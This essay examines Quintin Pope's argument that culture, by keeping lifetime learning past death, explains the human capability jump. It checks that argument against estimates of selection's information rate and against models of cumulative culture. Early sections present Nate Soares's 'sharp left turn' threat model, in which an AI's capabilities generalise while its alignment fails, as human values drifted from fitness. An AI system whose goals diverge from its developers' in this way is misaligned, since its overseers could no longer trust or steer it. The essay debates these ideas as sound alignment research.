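# Lifetime learning lost at death, and whether it explains the human capability jump and break from fitness

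## The argument that learning was lost at death until culture kept it

Lifetime learning is the change that experience makes in the brain of one animal or person between birth and death. A rat that has learned its way through a maze stores the route only in its brain. Its pups inherit its genes, which don't contain the route. When the rat dies, the route is lost, and a pup that needs it has to learn it from scratch.

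In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 2023), Quintin Pope proposed that the loss of learning at death had held back every species, that humans got around this loss through culture, and that the sudden rise in human capability followed. Pope was writing about artificial intelligence, but most of his argument rests on biology and prehistory. Two months later, the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced him as a doctoral student at Oregon State University and a leading researcher in shard theory, an approach to AI safety that looks for what AI training and human lifetime learning have in common.

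### A slow search and a fast one

Natural selection acts on differences that already exist within a population. Gene variants that lead animals to leave more surviving offspring become more common in the next generation. Biologists define an organism's fitness as its genetic contribution to later generations, including copies of its genes that relatives carry, so an animal can raise its fitness by feeding its sister's young. Writers on AI usually call this "inclusive genetic fitness."

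Natural selection can reasonably be described as a search through possible genomes, even though nobody runs it and it has no aim. The only feedback in this search comes from differences in reproduction. It arrives at most once per generation and carries little information, because a count of descendants doesn't show which habits, skills or mistakes produced it.

The brain carries out a second search inside the one carried out by natural selection. It adjusts its connections throughout the day in response to surprise, pleasure and pain, and an animal can get noticeably better at something in an afternoon. In what follows, natural selection is the outer process and the brain is the inner learner. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on gwern.net, describes many systems as nested like this, including firms and markets. In these systems, a slow outer test such as death,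 bankruptcy or failure to reproduce trains and constrains a fast inner learner, which needs far fewer examples but may be pursuing the wrong thing.

In an earlier post, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope divides any learning system into three levels. The genome sets up how a person learns, as training code does for an AI system. The connectome, the pattern of connections among brain cells, stores what the person has learned, as a neural network's weights do. Momentary brain activity then applies what is stored to the situation at hand. Selection acts directly on the genome and hardly at all on the connectome, so descendants do not inherit the skills and values that one generation acquires and have to learn them again from their surroundings.

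Those surroundings may include parents who demonstrate and explain, and so pass on culture, which here means information that an individual learns from others rather than inherits genetically. By this loose definition, a young animal that copies its mother's way of opening a nut has some culture. In cumulative culture, later generations build on earlier results and reach something that no individual could have worked out alone, such as a sailing ship.

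### Soares's analogy

Pope was answering a claim about AI that relies heavily on human evolution. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares called the evolution of humans by natural selection the only real example of intelligence developing that anyone can study. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers want.

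His example covers both ability and motive. Humans reached the Moon even though their brains had not been selected for rocketry over many generations. Once humans had machines, the airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity achieved by life on Earth began rising much faster. Selection had also shaped apes that ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and that could not reason about fitness. Their human descendants became able to reason about it but did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms and continued to enjoy good food.

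Soares expects AI to follow a similar path. He argues that at some point a system will start to work well far outside the conditions of its training, its abilities will improve sharply in many fields at once, and the training that had seemed to make it safe will fail to carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn". Besides the comparison with evolution, he argues that capable systems tend to converge on the same accurate and useful ways of thinking because these help with many different problems, whereas nothing comparable draws a system's goals toward the ones its developers prefer.

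Soares also says that some people answer him by arguing that humans outran other species simply by inventing culture. He declined to argue the point there, and Pope developed that reply at length in an essay the following year. Soares attributes the human advantage to a kind of intelligence, general enough to be dangerous, that humans have and chimpanzees lack, while Pope attributes it to the passing of learning from one lifetime to the next.

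### Two generations side by side

Pope sets out the life of one animal generation as a short sequence of events, and then does the same for one human generation.

| An animal generation | A human generation |
|---|---|
| A new generation begins life. | A new generation begins life. |
| Its members learn throughout their lives and together make many billions of learning steps. | Its members learn throughout their lives and together make many billions of learning steps. |
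| | They pass some fraction of what they know to the next generation through culture. |
| The generation dies, and all its learning vanishes. | The generation dies, and only some of its learning vanishes. |
| Differences in reproduction slightly shift the balance of traits in the species. | Differences in reproduction slightly shift the balance of traits in humanity. |

The argument depends on culture giving humans a second way to pass information from one generation to the next. Pope writes that animals can do so only through changes in the genome, and he makes no exception for animals that copy each other. He compares the human channel to knowledge distillation, a machine learning technique in which engineers train one model on the outputs of another. A child whose elders show her how to track game learns from better material than the forest alone would give her.

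One extra row matters so much because the inner learner, the brain, is much faster than the outer process, selection. Pope estimates that a brain makes about a billion updates for every step of selection, so culture would be about 100,000 times faster than genetic change even if people passed on only one ten-thousandth of what they learned.

In discussions of AI, an "overhang" is an existing but unused resource that can allow abrupt progress once somebody finds a way to use it. The supposed evolutionary overhang is the capability that lifetime learning could have supplied all along if its results had not been lost at death. Each generation could learn a great deal, but it used that capacity largely to rediscover what its parents had known. The underused resource would be this capacity to learn, rather than a store of old knowledge.

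Pope's main conclusion from this is that the human jump came from the removal of a bottleneck, not from brains suddenly becoming much better. On his account, the abilities of ancestral humans rose smoothly as their brains grew larger or more efficient, but for a long time this made little difference because so little of what people learned outlasted them. Progress sped up, he argues, when culture began to preserve some of that learning.

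A toy case shows how the pace can change while brains stay the same. Suppose each generation of some species works out 100 useful tricks and passes on none of them. The first generation knows 100 tricks, and so does the thousandth. Now let each generation add a single trick to a shared stock that it teaches to its young. The thousandth generation can learn 999 tricks from its elders before it discovers anything for itself. (The example ignores the time that teaching takes and the errors that creep in, and a serious model cannot ignore either.)

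Pope applies the same explanation to the breadth of human ability, which matters a good deal to Soares. He argues that people can do so many unrelated things because successive generations widened the range of experience available to learners, a process that includes what we now call science, and that a small change in the brain's design would not have had this effect. He thinks this explanation is complete: "I don't think there's anything else to explain here." That is a much stronger claim than saying that culture helped, which few would dispute.

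The essay drew attention well beyond the forum where Pope posted it. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, opened a contest for work that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. On 29 September, Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named Pope's essay as one of two winners of a $50,000 first prize, out of 135 submissions. Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and sometimes liked a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. The prize prompted a rebuttal within a week, and the dispute has continued since. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a long review from January 2025, examines which parts of Soares's original post still hold up.

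### Pace and fitness

There are two explanations in Pope's essay, and a reader can easily mistake support for one as support for the other.

The argument makes two claims. The first is that human capability rose as fast as it did because learning, once lost at death, came to be partly retained. The second is that the same disparity between fast learning and slow selection explains the break from fitness, meaning that modern humans no longer behave in ways that come near to maximizing their fitness.

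Pope describes both the jump in human capability and the mismatch between human values and fitness as easy to predict. Read closely, his sentence gives them somewhat different causes. It attributes the jump to the extreme disparity in resources between the outer process and the inner learner, and the mismatch to the two-level arrangement itself. Elsewhere he combines these causes. He writes that to repeat what happened in human evolution, an AI developer would have to build an inner learner whose training objective does not refer to human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process has, and let it run with no supervision. In his notes to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he matches each condition to its biological counterpart. For instance, the brain's own training signals do not refer to fitness, and selection does not intervene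 when an animal is learning the wrong lesson. He does not say how much of the mismatch comes from the disparity and how much from the other conditions.

The claim about pace could be true even if the claim about fitness is false. Suppose two islands have people with identical brains, who learn at the same speed and pass on the same share of what they learn. On the eastern island, people want grandchildren who live to adulthood above almost anything else. On the western island, they want sweet food and sex, which in earlier times normally led to children. After five hundred years, both islands have advanced far faster than genetic evolution would have allowed. The easterners have used their inventions to improve granaries, wells and midwifery, and their population has grown, while the westerners have developed confectionery and contraceptives, and their population is shrinking.

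Retained learning explains the pace on both islands but not why only one of them broke from fitness, because the speed of learning, the speed of selection and the share of learning retained are the same on each. The islanders differ in what they want. Anyone who attributes the human break to the disparity therefore needs a further claim, perhaps that fast learners tend to end up with the western islanders' wants, or that selection is too slow to correct such wants once the surroundings have changed.

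### If the mechanism is known and absent

Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind humanity's sharp left turn, and if that mechanism does not apply to AI development, then there is no reason to refer to evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the rebuttal that followed the prize, accurately describes his unusual argument as a claim that human evolution supports nobody's side, including his own.

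He illustrates the reasoning with a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Other carmakers might take this as a warning about cars in general, until they discover that insane space clowns run the company and have been fitting landmines as hubcaps. Once the carmakers know this, the explosions are no further evidence about their own designs, provided the landmines are the whole cause and no other company is fitting them.

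Those two provisos correspond to two premises that need testing. The first is that we understand the mechanism, which is mostly a question of biology and prehistory. It requires that other animals lose nearly everything they learn when they die, that retained learning can build up in the way Pope describes, and that the human rise came when retention improved, not when brains did. The second is that the mechanism is absent from AI, which is a question of engineering. Pope argues that developers do not train a system for billions of steps only to delete it after one step of some outer search.

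Pope's conditional, as he words it, covers only the pace of AI development. He makes a parallel argument about the break from fitness, which needs its own support. His conclusion also leaves room for a very rapid rise in AI capability, which he thinks could still happen by other routes, such as AI systems that do AI research or gather new training data for themselves. If one of his premises turns out to be false, forecasters would again have some reason to consult human evolution, but that alone would not make Soares's forecast true.

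## Calculations of how far lifetime learning outpaces natural selection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope estimates how far learning outpaces selection by assuming that a brain makes two updates per second, that a generation lasts 20 years, and that one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns enters a lasting cultural stock. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, so one brain makes about 1.26 billion updates in a generation (Pope writes 1.2 billion), while selection takes one step. Dividing the learning steps in one lifetime by the selection steps in one generation gives the speed ratio, a little over a billion. Multiplying this by the share of learning that people pass on gives the retained ratio, about 126,000, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

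The multiplication is right, but the result is proportional to each input. One brain update every ten seconds gives a retained ratio of about 6,300, and a hundred per second gives 6.3 million. Pope calls his rate of two per second conservative but cites no measurement for it, and the one in 10,000 is also a cautious guess. The result also depends on the length of a generation. At Pope's rate, an animal that starts breeding at three months has made about 16 million updates by then, roughly an eightieth of the human figure. If the supposed reserve of learning grows with the speed ratio, mice had a much smaller reserve than elephants.

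### What the update count takes for granted

Pope's calculation assigns 7,200 updates to an hour spent staring at a candle and the same number to an hour spent learning to tie knots. Many of the changes in a brain presumably cancel each other out, repeat earlier ones or fade by the next morning. The calculation also starts by counting updates but then takes one ten-thousandth of the *information* that a generation has learned. This is valid only if updates carry about the same amount of information on average, regardless of who makes them and what they concern.

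Pope thinks the brain probably has a better method of improving itself at each step, so that one update gathers more information than one round of selection. He gives no figure for this, though the retained ratio depends heavily on it. If a round of selection gathered as much information as 1,000 brain updates, the ratio would fall from 126,000 to 126. If it gathered as much as 126,000 updates, culture and genes would advance at the same speed.

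A round of selection may be worth a lot. In a population of 10,000 animals, births and deaths test 10,000 genomes and shift the frequencies of gene variants at many places in the genome at once. Pope counts all of this as one step but counts every update in a single person's brain. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that the cost of selection can instead be the number of plants or animals a breeder raises, or the number of candidate solutions a program evaluates when it simulates evolution. Counted that way, one generation is 10,000 trials, and one brain makes only 126,000 updates per trial, even before most of the results are lost at death.

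The 10,000 individuals have all learned the same thing, so adding up their updates to get back to a billion per trial would count the same learning 10,000 times.

Pope also uses the billion figure to mean different things. In one of his notes, it describes how often a system changes its parameters. In his list of what an AI developer would have to do to repeat human evolution, it is a difference in "optimization power", and elsewhere in the essay it is the size of a resource overhang. The arithmetic supports only the first use, because changing parameters a billion times more often does not make a process a billion times more useful.

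### What selection adds in a generation

A commenter on Pope's essay described the contrast between evolution and AI training as a mismatch in "feedback-bitrate". Geneticists have been trying to estimate evolution's rate since at least 1961. A bit is the information needed to answer one yes-or-no question, or to halve a set of possibilities. Bits can be used to measure both learning and selection, though imperfectly.

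*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, gives a simple version of the calculation. If a couple has 16 offspring and only two reproduce, selection has kept one in eight. That is three halvings, so selection has supplied at most 3 bits. Yudkowsky puts the usual figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, since the animals that die young are not always the least fit. That bit is the total for all the genetic variants under selection across the whole population. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution*, a wiki summary of the argument, explains that if every couple in a species has 16 young, the species gains 3 bits in total, not 3 bits per couple.

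The early professional estimates are about as low. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura measured genetic information by how improbable a genome would be if it had arisen by chance. The rate of gain, in his account, is proportional to the fitness a population gives up while a better gene variant replaces a worse one. From this he estimated that animals had accumulated something like 100 million bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago. That averages 0.2 bits per year, or 0.2 to 1 bit per generation for animals that breed at one to five years old.

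Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates and defends a limit that he first derived in 1995. He counts only information that shows in bodies and behaviour. For example, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit of this information than a species split evenly between blue and brown. His limit for a species in which each pair has N offspring is log2(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. Four offspring per pair allow 1 bit and 16 allow 3, as in Yudkowsky's example.

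These are ceilings, and Worden thinks real species usually fall well below them. He imagines a useful new organ or habit that needs 40 bits of design and raises the number of offspring by 20 percent. The chance that any one animal gets all 40 bits right by luck is about one in a trillion, so the new trait has to arrive in stages, say ten stages of 4 bits that each bring a 2 percent advantage. At the start of a stage, about one animal in 16 has the right combination by chance, and with a 2 percent advantage this group needs some 130 generations to grow to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, and 40 bits over 1,300 generations is 0.03 bits per generation. (He leaves out the time it takes for new variants to appear, which would lower the rate further.)

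The physicist David MacKay reached a much higher number in 1999. Worden wrote his paper largely to refute it, and he quotes MacKay's model. Each genome in the model has G positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good positions. The population doubles in each generation, and then only the fitter half breeds.

In a genome of 10,000 positions set at random, the average individual has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50, so breeding from the better half raises the average by about 40. When parents mix their genomes, their children are again spread out around the new average, and the next generation can make a similar gain. Without mixing, further gains depend on favorable mutations, and MacKay found a gain of about 1 bit per generation. Mixing raises the gain to the order of the square root of the genome's size in bits. For humans, using Worden's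 figure of 100 million bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

Worden mainly objects to the assumption that good positions simply add up. Many chemical processes in a cell need a chain of enzymes, and the chain fails if any one of them does. In such cases fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. He also objects that only an observer who already knew which positions were good could measure MacKay's kind of information. The first objection is fair for enzymes and probably for much of the wiring of an eye or a brain. But Worden also calls MacKay's result irrelevant to any living species, which seems too strong, because large genetic surveys show that many traits depend on a great many genes with small effects.

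Hledík and colleagues give a more general answer without MacKay's assumption. They compare the outcomes of many hypothetical reruns of the same stretch of evolution, some with selection and some without. The more the two sets of outcomes differ, the more information selection has added. They prove that the gain per generation cannot exceed k × N × C, where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies. It is the sum, over all genotypes, of each genotype's share of the population times its relative fitness times the base-2 logarithm of that fitness.

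If half a population has 20 percent more offspring than average and the other half has 20 percent fewer, C is about 0.03 bits. Hledík and colleagues use this value of C in an example with an effective population of 10,000, roughly the figure geneticists use for ancestral humans. The ceiling is then 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation.

That is far above 1 bit because selection can act weakly on each gene. If only the carriers of one new variant breed, the variant takes over in a single generation, but most of the variation in fitness is used up forcing the population along an extremely unlikely path, and the information gained is no more than the early limits allow. Weak selection only shifts the odds that a variant will eventually take over or disappear, and it can yield up to N times as much information for the same variation in fitness. In one of the paper's simulations, selection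 acted on 1,000 places in the genome and barely changed any of them. Each held about 0.09 bits, but together they held 88 bits, enough to move the trait they controlled far from where chance would have left it.

Kimura and Worden modelled evolution as if chance played no part in which variants spread, and Hledík and colleagues attribute the much stricter early limits to that assumption. Worden's paper came out within months of theirs and does not discuss their result. The ceiling from Hledík and colleagues seems the best founded of these figures, since it holds whatever form selection takes, but the actual rate may be lower. At 600 bits per generation, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues consider this unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains. The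 true rate for our ancestors could plausibly be anywhere from a small fraction of a bit to hundreds of bits per generation.

### What one person learns

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) roughly estimated how much a person knows about a language: its sounds, the forms and meanings of its words, how common the words are, and its grammar. Their best guess for an average English-speaking adult is 12.5 million bits, most of it word meanings and very little of it grammar. That is just under 1.6 megabytes, or about 1,900 bits per day over 18 years.

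This makes it possible to check Pope's guess that a brain update is worth more than a round of selection. At two updates per second, a person makes about 1.14 billion updates in 18 years. If people learned only language, they would need about 90 updates to gain one bit, so an update would be worth about a ninetieth of a round of selection under the 1-bit limit. But people also learn faces, places, recipes and how to ride a bicycle. For Pope's guess to hold even under the 1-bit limit, everything a person learns would have to total about 90 times as much information as language alone, which may be true. If selection instead gains 600 bits per generation, a person would have to learn about 95 gigabytes by age 20, which is much harder to believe.

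The gap could remain even if Pope's guess is wrong. Worden supposes, for illustration, that selection added a tenth of a bit per generation to the design of animal brains. Over the roughly 100 million generations since complex animals appeared, this adds up to 10 million bits, which he treats as a rough upper limit on the design of any animal's brain. On these figures, an eighteen-year-old has learned more bits about English than selection put into the design of the human brain over half a billion years.

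Comparing numbers of bits doesn't measure their effects. A gene variant that lets the brain grow for a few weeks longer may account for only a few bits, yet it can affect everything its carriers learn in every later generation, far more than a few bits that help someone tell a heron from an egret. Worden concludes that humans share about 99 percent of their brain design with other primates and differ from them mostly in size and computing power. That conclusion doesn't depend much on which limit is right, because human brains have been growing quickly for only about two million years, a small part of the time that brains have existed. At any steady rate of gain, little of their design can be new. (Worden equates two million years with 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. At 20 years each, there were 100,000.) This fits Pope's view that selection made few changes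 to the brain's architecture during the human rise, though those few changes may still have had large effects.

### The ratios side by side

The table divides one lifetime of learning by one generation of selection, first in Pope's unit and then in bits. The last column applies Pope's assumption that people pass on one part in 10,000 of what they learn. The rows in bits use only the estimate for language learning, so they understate everything a person learns.

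| Unit and source for selection | Learning in one lifetime | Selection in one generation | Speed ratio | Retained ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates (Pope) | 1.26 billion | 1 | 1.26 billion | 126,000 |
| Bits (Worden's 40-bit example) | 12.5 million | 0.03 | about 400 million | about 40,000 |
| Bits (the 1-bit limit) | 12.5 million | 1 | 12.5 million | 1,250 |
| Bits (Hledík and colleagues, favourable case) | 12.5 million | 600 | about 21,000 | about 2 |
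| Bits (MacKay's model) | 12.5 million | 10,000 | 1,250 | about 0.1 |

In every row, a person takes in at least a thousand times as much information in one lifetime as selection adds to the whole population in one generation. The entire human genome could hold at most 6 billion bits, and with that number in MacKay's formula instead of 100 million, a person learning language still takes in about 160 times as much as selection adds. So Pope is right that lifetime learning is much faster than selection, however the geneticists' dispute is resolved.

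The gap ranges from about a thousand to about a billion, and the retained ratio falls below 1 in the last row, where a culture that keeps one part in 10,000 of what a single person learns gains information more slowly than the genes do. I would not put much weight on that row, since it depends on the most generous model of selection and on language alone. If people learn 90 times as much as their language contains, its retained ratio rises to about 11. Still, Pope's figure of 100,000 clearly depends on his choice of unit, so one can't quote it as a measurement of how much faster culture moves.

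Culture would have to keep only a small fraction of what people learn to match selection. Under the 1-bit limit, it would have to keep one part in 12.5 million of one person's language-sized learning. In the favourable case of Hledík and colleagues, it would have to keep one part in 21,000, or 600 bits, about as much as a single line of plain text. A population of several thousand people could match even the fastest selection in the table, 10,000 bits, by adding one long paragraph's worth of useful and lasting knowledge to its stock every generation. This low requirement is the strongest support these numbers give Pope's argument.

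The selection column counts only what is new in each generation, whereas the learning column counts everything a person learns, new or not. The child's elders already knew almost all of those 12.5 million bits. Genes pass more information from parent to child than a language does. A human genome carries up to 6 billion bits, or up to 480 times as much, though much of it probably has no function. To compare how much new information learning and selection add, one would need to know how much a generation learns that nobody knew before, and neither Pope's updates nor the estimate for language provides that.

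### Ten million lifetimes and one nut

The speed ratio therefore doesn't give the size of the supposed reserve, the evolutionary overhang. Neither Pope nor the geneticists make the argument that follows, which is an inference from the arithmetic.

Suppose a species of ape lives in a forest with one kind of hard nut. Each generation has 10,000 members, and every one works out how to crack the nut, but none teaches its young. After 1,000 generations, the species has lost ten million lifetimes of learning. If each animal needed 100 hours of practice, that is 7.2 trillion updates at Pope's rate. Yet if the same apes had taught their young perfectly from the first generation on, they would still know only how to crack the nut after 1,000 generations.

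The apes lost what they had learned over ten million lifetimes, but nearly all of them had learned the same technique. If the technique takes 1,000 bits to describe, the species learned 10 billion bits about nuts but could have kept only 1,000, because the other copies add nothing. Over 1,000 generations, that averages one new bit per generation, exactly what the traditional limit allows selection. Counting updates would therefore greatly overstate how much learning could have been kept, which was very little.

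Some learning is new in every lifetime but can't accumulate, because later generations can't use it. An ape learns which tree has ripe figs this week, which neighbour bites and where the leopard slept last night. Learning can add to a lasting stock only if it is both new to the population and useful after the learner's death, so an estimate of the reserve has to multiply total learning by the share that meets both conditions. In the nut example, that share is one in ten million.

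Pope's one part in 10,000 seems too high if he means it to count only new and lasting additions. If that share applied to language-sized learning, each person would add 1,250 bits that nobody else had added. A population of 10,000 would then add 12.5 million bits, as much as an entire language, every 20 years. That seems far too much for Stone Age foragers, whose tools often changed little over very long periods. Either the share of new learning was much smaller than one in 10,000, or most people's contributions duplicated those of their neighbours.

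A better reply for Pope is that repetition takes time, which teaching would have freed. A young ape who can learn nut-cracking from its mother in ten hours instead of a hundred has ninety hours left over, in which it might discover something else. This gain is closer to what Pope needs, since his argument concerns a capacity to learn that went largely to waste. But the ape may just as well spend those hours eating. Freed time leads to new knowledge only if the animal explores, something useful is within its reach, and others learn what it found before it dies.

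The forest may limit how much the apes can learn. If it offers forty useful tricks that one ape could work out unaided, a thousand generations with perfect memory will end up with those forty, and will probably have found most of them early. To get further, the apes have to find things that only an ape who already knows some of the forty could find. Whether they can depends on their brains and on what the forest contains, and can't be determined by adding up the learning their ancestors lost.

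## Mathematical models of when retained learning accumulates

The retained ratio describes what one generation hands on to the next. How much a people end up knowing also depends on how well later generations hold on to it. A small illustrative model keeps the two apart:

next stock = s × old stock + f × L

L is what one person learns in a lifetime, f is the share of it that enters a common stock of knowledge, and s is the share of the existing stock that survives from one generation to the next. The rest of the stock is lost because people die before teaching it or because their pupils learn it incorrectly.

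With Pope's figures, 1.2 billion brain updates for L and one in 10,000 for f, each generation adds 120,000 updates' worth of learning. If s is 0.9, each generation also loses a tenth of the existing stock. At first the additions far exceed the losses, but the losses grow with the stock until they equal the additions at 1.2 million updates. The stock then stays at that level, which is a thousandth of what one person learns in a lifetime.

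More generally, the stock levels off at f × L ÷ (1 − s).

| Share of the stock that survives each generation (s) | Level at which the stock settles | Compared with one lifetime's learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 million | a thousandth |
| 0.99 | 12 million | a hundredth |
| 0.999 | 120 million | a tenth |
| 0.9999 | 1.2 billion | equal |
| 1 | none; it grows by 120,000 per generation | equal after 10,000 generations |

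The common stock can match a single lifetime's learning only if people lose no more than one part in 10,000 of the stock per generation. Even then, it takes about 7,000 generations to reach half that level.

Faster brains would raise the ceiling without removing it. If people learned ten times as fast, every ceiling in the table would be ten times higher, the same increase as raising s from 0.9 to 0.99. The speed ratio doesn't determine s, because a fast learner can teach poorly or die young. No real population keeps everything it learns, so lasting growth has to come from something the model leaves out.

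### When old knowledge leads to new

Somebody who has twine can discover nets, and somebody who has nets can learn about fish that never come near the shore. To allow for this, let each generation also make new discoveries in proportion to the stock it inherits, and call that proportion g:

next stock = (s + g) × old stock + f × L

If s stays at 0.9 and g is 0.09, their sum is 0.99 and the stock levels off at 12 million. If g is 0.11 instead, the sum is 1.01 and the stock grows without limit. Starting from zero, it then passes one lifetime's learning after about 460 generations, or some 9,000 years, and eventually doubles every 70 generations.

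This is probably the most favourable version of Pope's argument. A difference of two percentage points in g, which might come from slightly better brains or slightly larger camps, separates a culture that stalls from one that grows indefinitely, so a gradual change in our ancestors could have had a sudden result. But the result is sudden because s + g passes 1, and L is not part of that sum. Learning ten times as fast would shorten the wait from 460 generations to about 240. In a population whose s + g is 0.99, it would only raise the ceiling, unless the faster learners also made more discoveries from what they inherited.

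Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) reached a similar conclusion in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*. They began with historical records in which the number of poems, musical works or scientific discoveries grows exponentially, and asked which human capacities could produce such growth. In their models, transmission alone could not, and culture grew exponentially only if it also made people more creative. In the stock model, better transmission raises s, but even when s reaches its limit of 1, the stock gains the same amount every generation unless g is positive.

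Jacob Cannell argues, without giving equations, that civilization could not begin until people transmitted enough new information to "overcome the dissipative loss of death". He makes this argument in a comment on *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit's response to Pope's prize-winning essay. He thinks crossing this threshold required symbolic language, because no other channel could carry much general knowledge about the world.

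The first version of the stock model has no such critical point, because passing on ten times as much gives ten times the stock, whatever the starting share. Cannell's threshold appears only with the feedback in the second version, at s + g = 1. Kulveit describes what looks like the same condition in terms borrowed from epidemiology. He suggests that cultural items began to spread and evolve on their own once R, the average number of successors per item, exceeded 1.

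Cannell and Kulveit disagree about what took humans past the threshold. Cannell emphasizes the amount of information passed on, while Kulveit thinks our ancestors may have been able to pass on plenty of information but had nothing valuable enough to pass on. He imagines a world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. Any ape could remember 128 bits, so the change would come when somebody happened on the right string. Such a discovery would raise g abruptly and leave L and f unchanged. The equation is consistent with both histories, but Pope's argument depends on retention having been the obstacle.

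### Loss and combination

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a group's culture as a list of traits. A group can invent at most ten traits from scratch, and it starts with two. At each step, the group invents another, combines two traits, modifies one, or loses one. The probabilities of these four events add up to 1. Each trait has a usefulness score. A modified trait scores slightly higher or lower than the original, and the group is more likely to lose its less useful traits. Lewis and Laland ran each simulation for 5,000 events and averaged the results over the last 1,000.

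Cumulative culture appeared only if losses made up half of all events or fewer. At exactly half, a little appeared, and at 40 percent, much more did. Below 40 percent, it seemed inevitable as long as groups sometimes combined or modified what they had. The loss rate accounted for 75 percent of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30 percent for combination and 10 percent for modification. Invention from scratch had no detectable effect.

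The threshold at one half partly follows from counting. An event that isn't a loss adds at most one trait, so if more than half of all events are losses, the list can't keep growing. If 40 percent are losses, it can gain up to one trait every five events, or 1,000 over a whole run. Lewis and Laland recognised that a lower loss rate in this set-up automatically means more creative events, so they reran the simulation with the four rates independent of one another. Loss still mattered most, either alone or in interaction with the other rates.

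Comparing two of their settings is more useful for testing Pope's argument, because the loss rate is 0.4 in both. In these runs, events came faster as the number of traits grew. With rates of 0.3 for invention, 0.1 for combination and 0.2 for modification, the number of traits levelled off. With rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it grew exponentially. Only ten traits can be invented from scratch, so a group soon runs out of things to invent, and after that only combination and modification can add much. Those two rates add up to 0.3 in the first setting, below the loss rate, and to 0.5 in the second, above it. Retention was equally good in both settings, so the outcome depended on how often people combined and modified the traits they had kept.

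Lewis and Laland used the loss rate as a stand-in for copying accuracy, rather than simulating teaching or imitation. They based this on earlier work in which a small gain in accuracy made traits last far longer. They noted that nobody had data on how accurately any species copies, so their model can't show that chimpanzees have a loss rate of 0.6 or people 0.4. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cumulative Culture* adds that accurate copying isn't enough by itself, because learners must also keep improvements in preference to other changes, such as by copying whoever seems most successful. Lewis and Laland build in this preference by making groups lose the less useful traits first.

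Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, argue more basically that existing models are biased toward endless growth. Nothing in these models stops a culture from growing once its additions outpace its losses. Exceptions to such growth would include the apes whose forest offers only forty tricks and a people who do better with a simpler tool than a more complicated one.

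In their own simulation, a string of 0s and 1s represents everything a society knows, and a second string represents the problems it faces. The closer the match between the strings, the more effective the culture. If E is the closeness of the match, from 0 to 1, the society's resources are:

resources = length of problem string × E − length of culture string × (1 − E)

If both strings are ten symbols long and E is 0.8, the society produces 8 units and wastes 2, which leaves 6. If E is 0.5, it breaks even. It spends what it has on trying changes that each delete, flip or insert one symbol in either string. It adopts some changes because they improve the match and others by chance.

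About 98 percent of the runs ended because the society ran out of resources. When the society adopted almost nothing by chance, both strings usually stayed short, averaging about 11 symbols, because a society whose culture already fits its few problems has little reason to change either. Open-ended growth occurred under a narrow range of conditions. Chance changes had to keep disturbing the match between culture and problems, selection had to be strong enough to repair it, and the growing list of problems had to yield resources for further changes.

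The 98 percent pools every combination of settings that Winters and Charbonneau tried, including many in which societies adopt changes almost at random, so it doesn't estimate how often real societies fail. But no learners die in their model, and most of its cultures still stagnate. If they are even roughly right, a species that stopped losing learning at death could still have stagnated for other reasons.

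### How many learners a skill needs

In the stock model, the share that survives, s, is fixed, but in reality it must depend on the skill and on who is there to learn it. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models one way this could happen. Suppose N people each have some level of skill at, say, making fishhooks. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled of them. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

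Henrich assumes that the results of copying an expert follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a long tail on the upper side. The most common result falls short of the expert's level by α, and β measures how widely the results are spread.

The average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577 × β above its most common value. In a group of N people, the best is typically β × ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Start from today's average. The expert stands β × ln N above it, the most common copy falls α below the expert, and the average copy is 0.577 × β better than the most common one. Adding these up gives Henrich's main equation:

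change in average skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero, so the critical number of learners is e^(α/β − 0.577). A group with fewer learners than this gets steadily worse even though everyone copies the best person available, while a larger group improves even though the typical pupil never equals the teacher.

Mesoudi's *Model 9*, a tutorial that reproduces the model in computer code, uses a ratio of α to β of 7 for a simple skill and 9 for a difficult one, which gives critical numbers of about 620 and 4,550 learners. A population of 1,000 would therefore keep improving at the simple skill but lose the difficult one. Raising the ratio by one multiplies the number of learners needed by 2.7, so slightly better teaching could help a difficult craft as much as a much larger population would.

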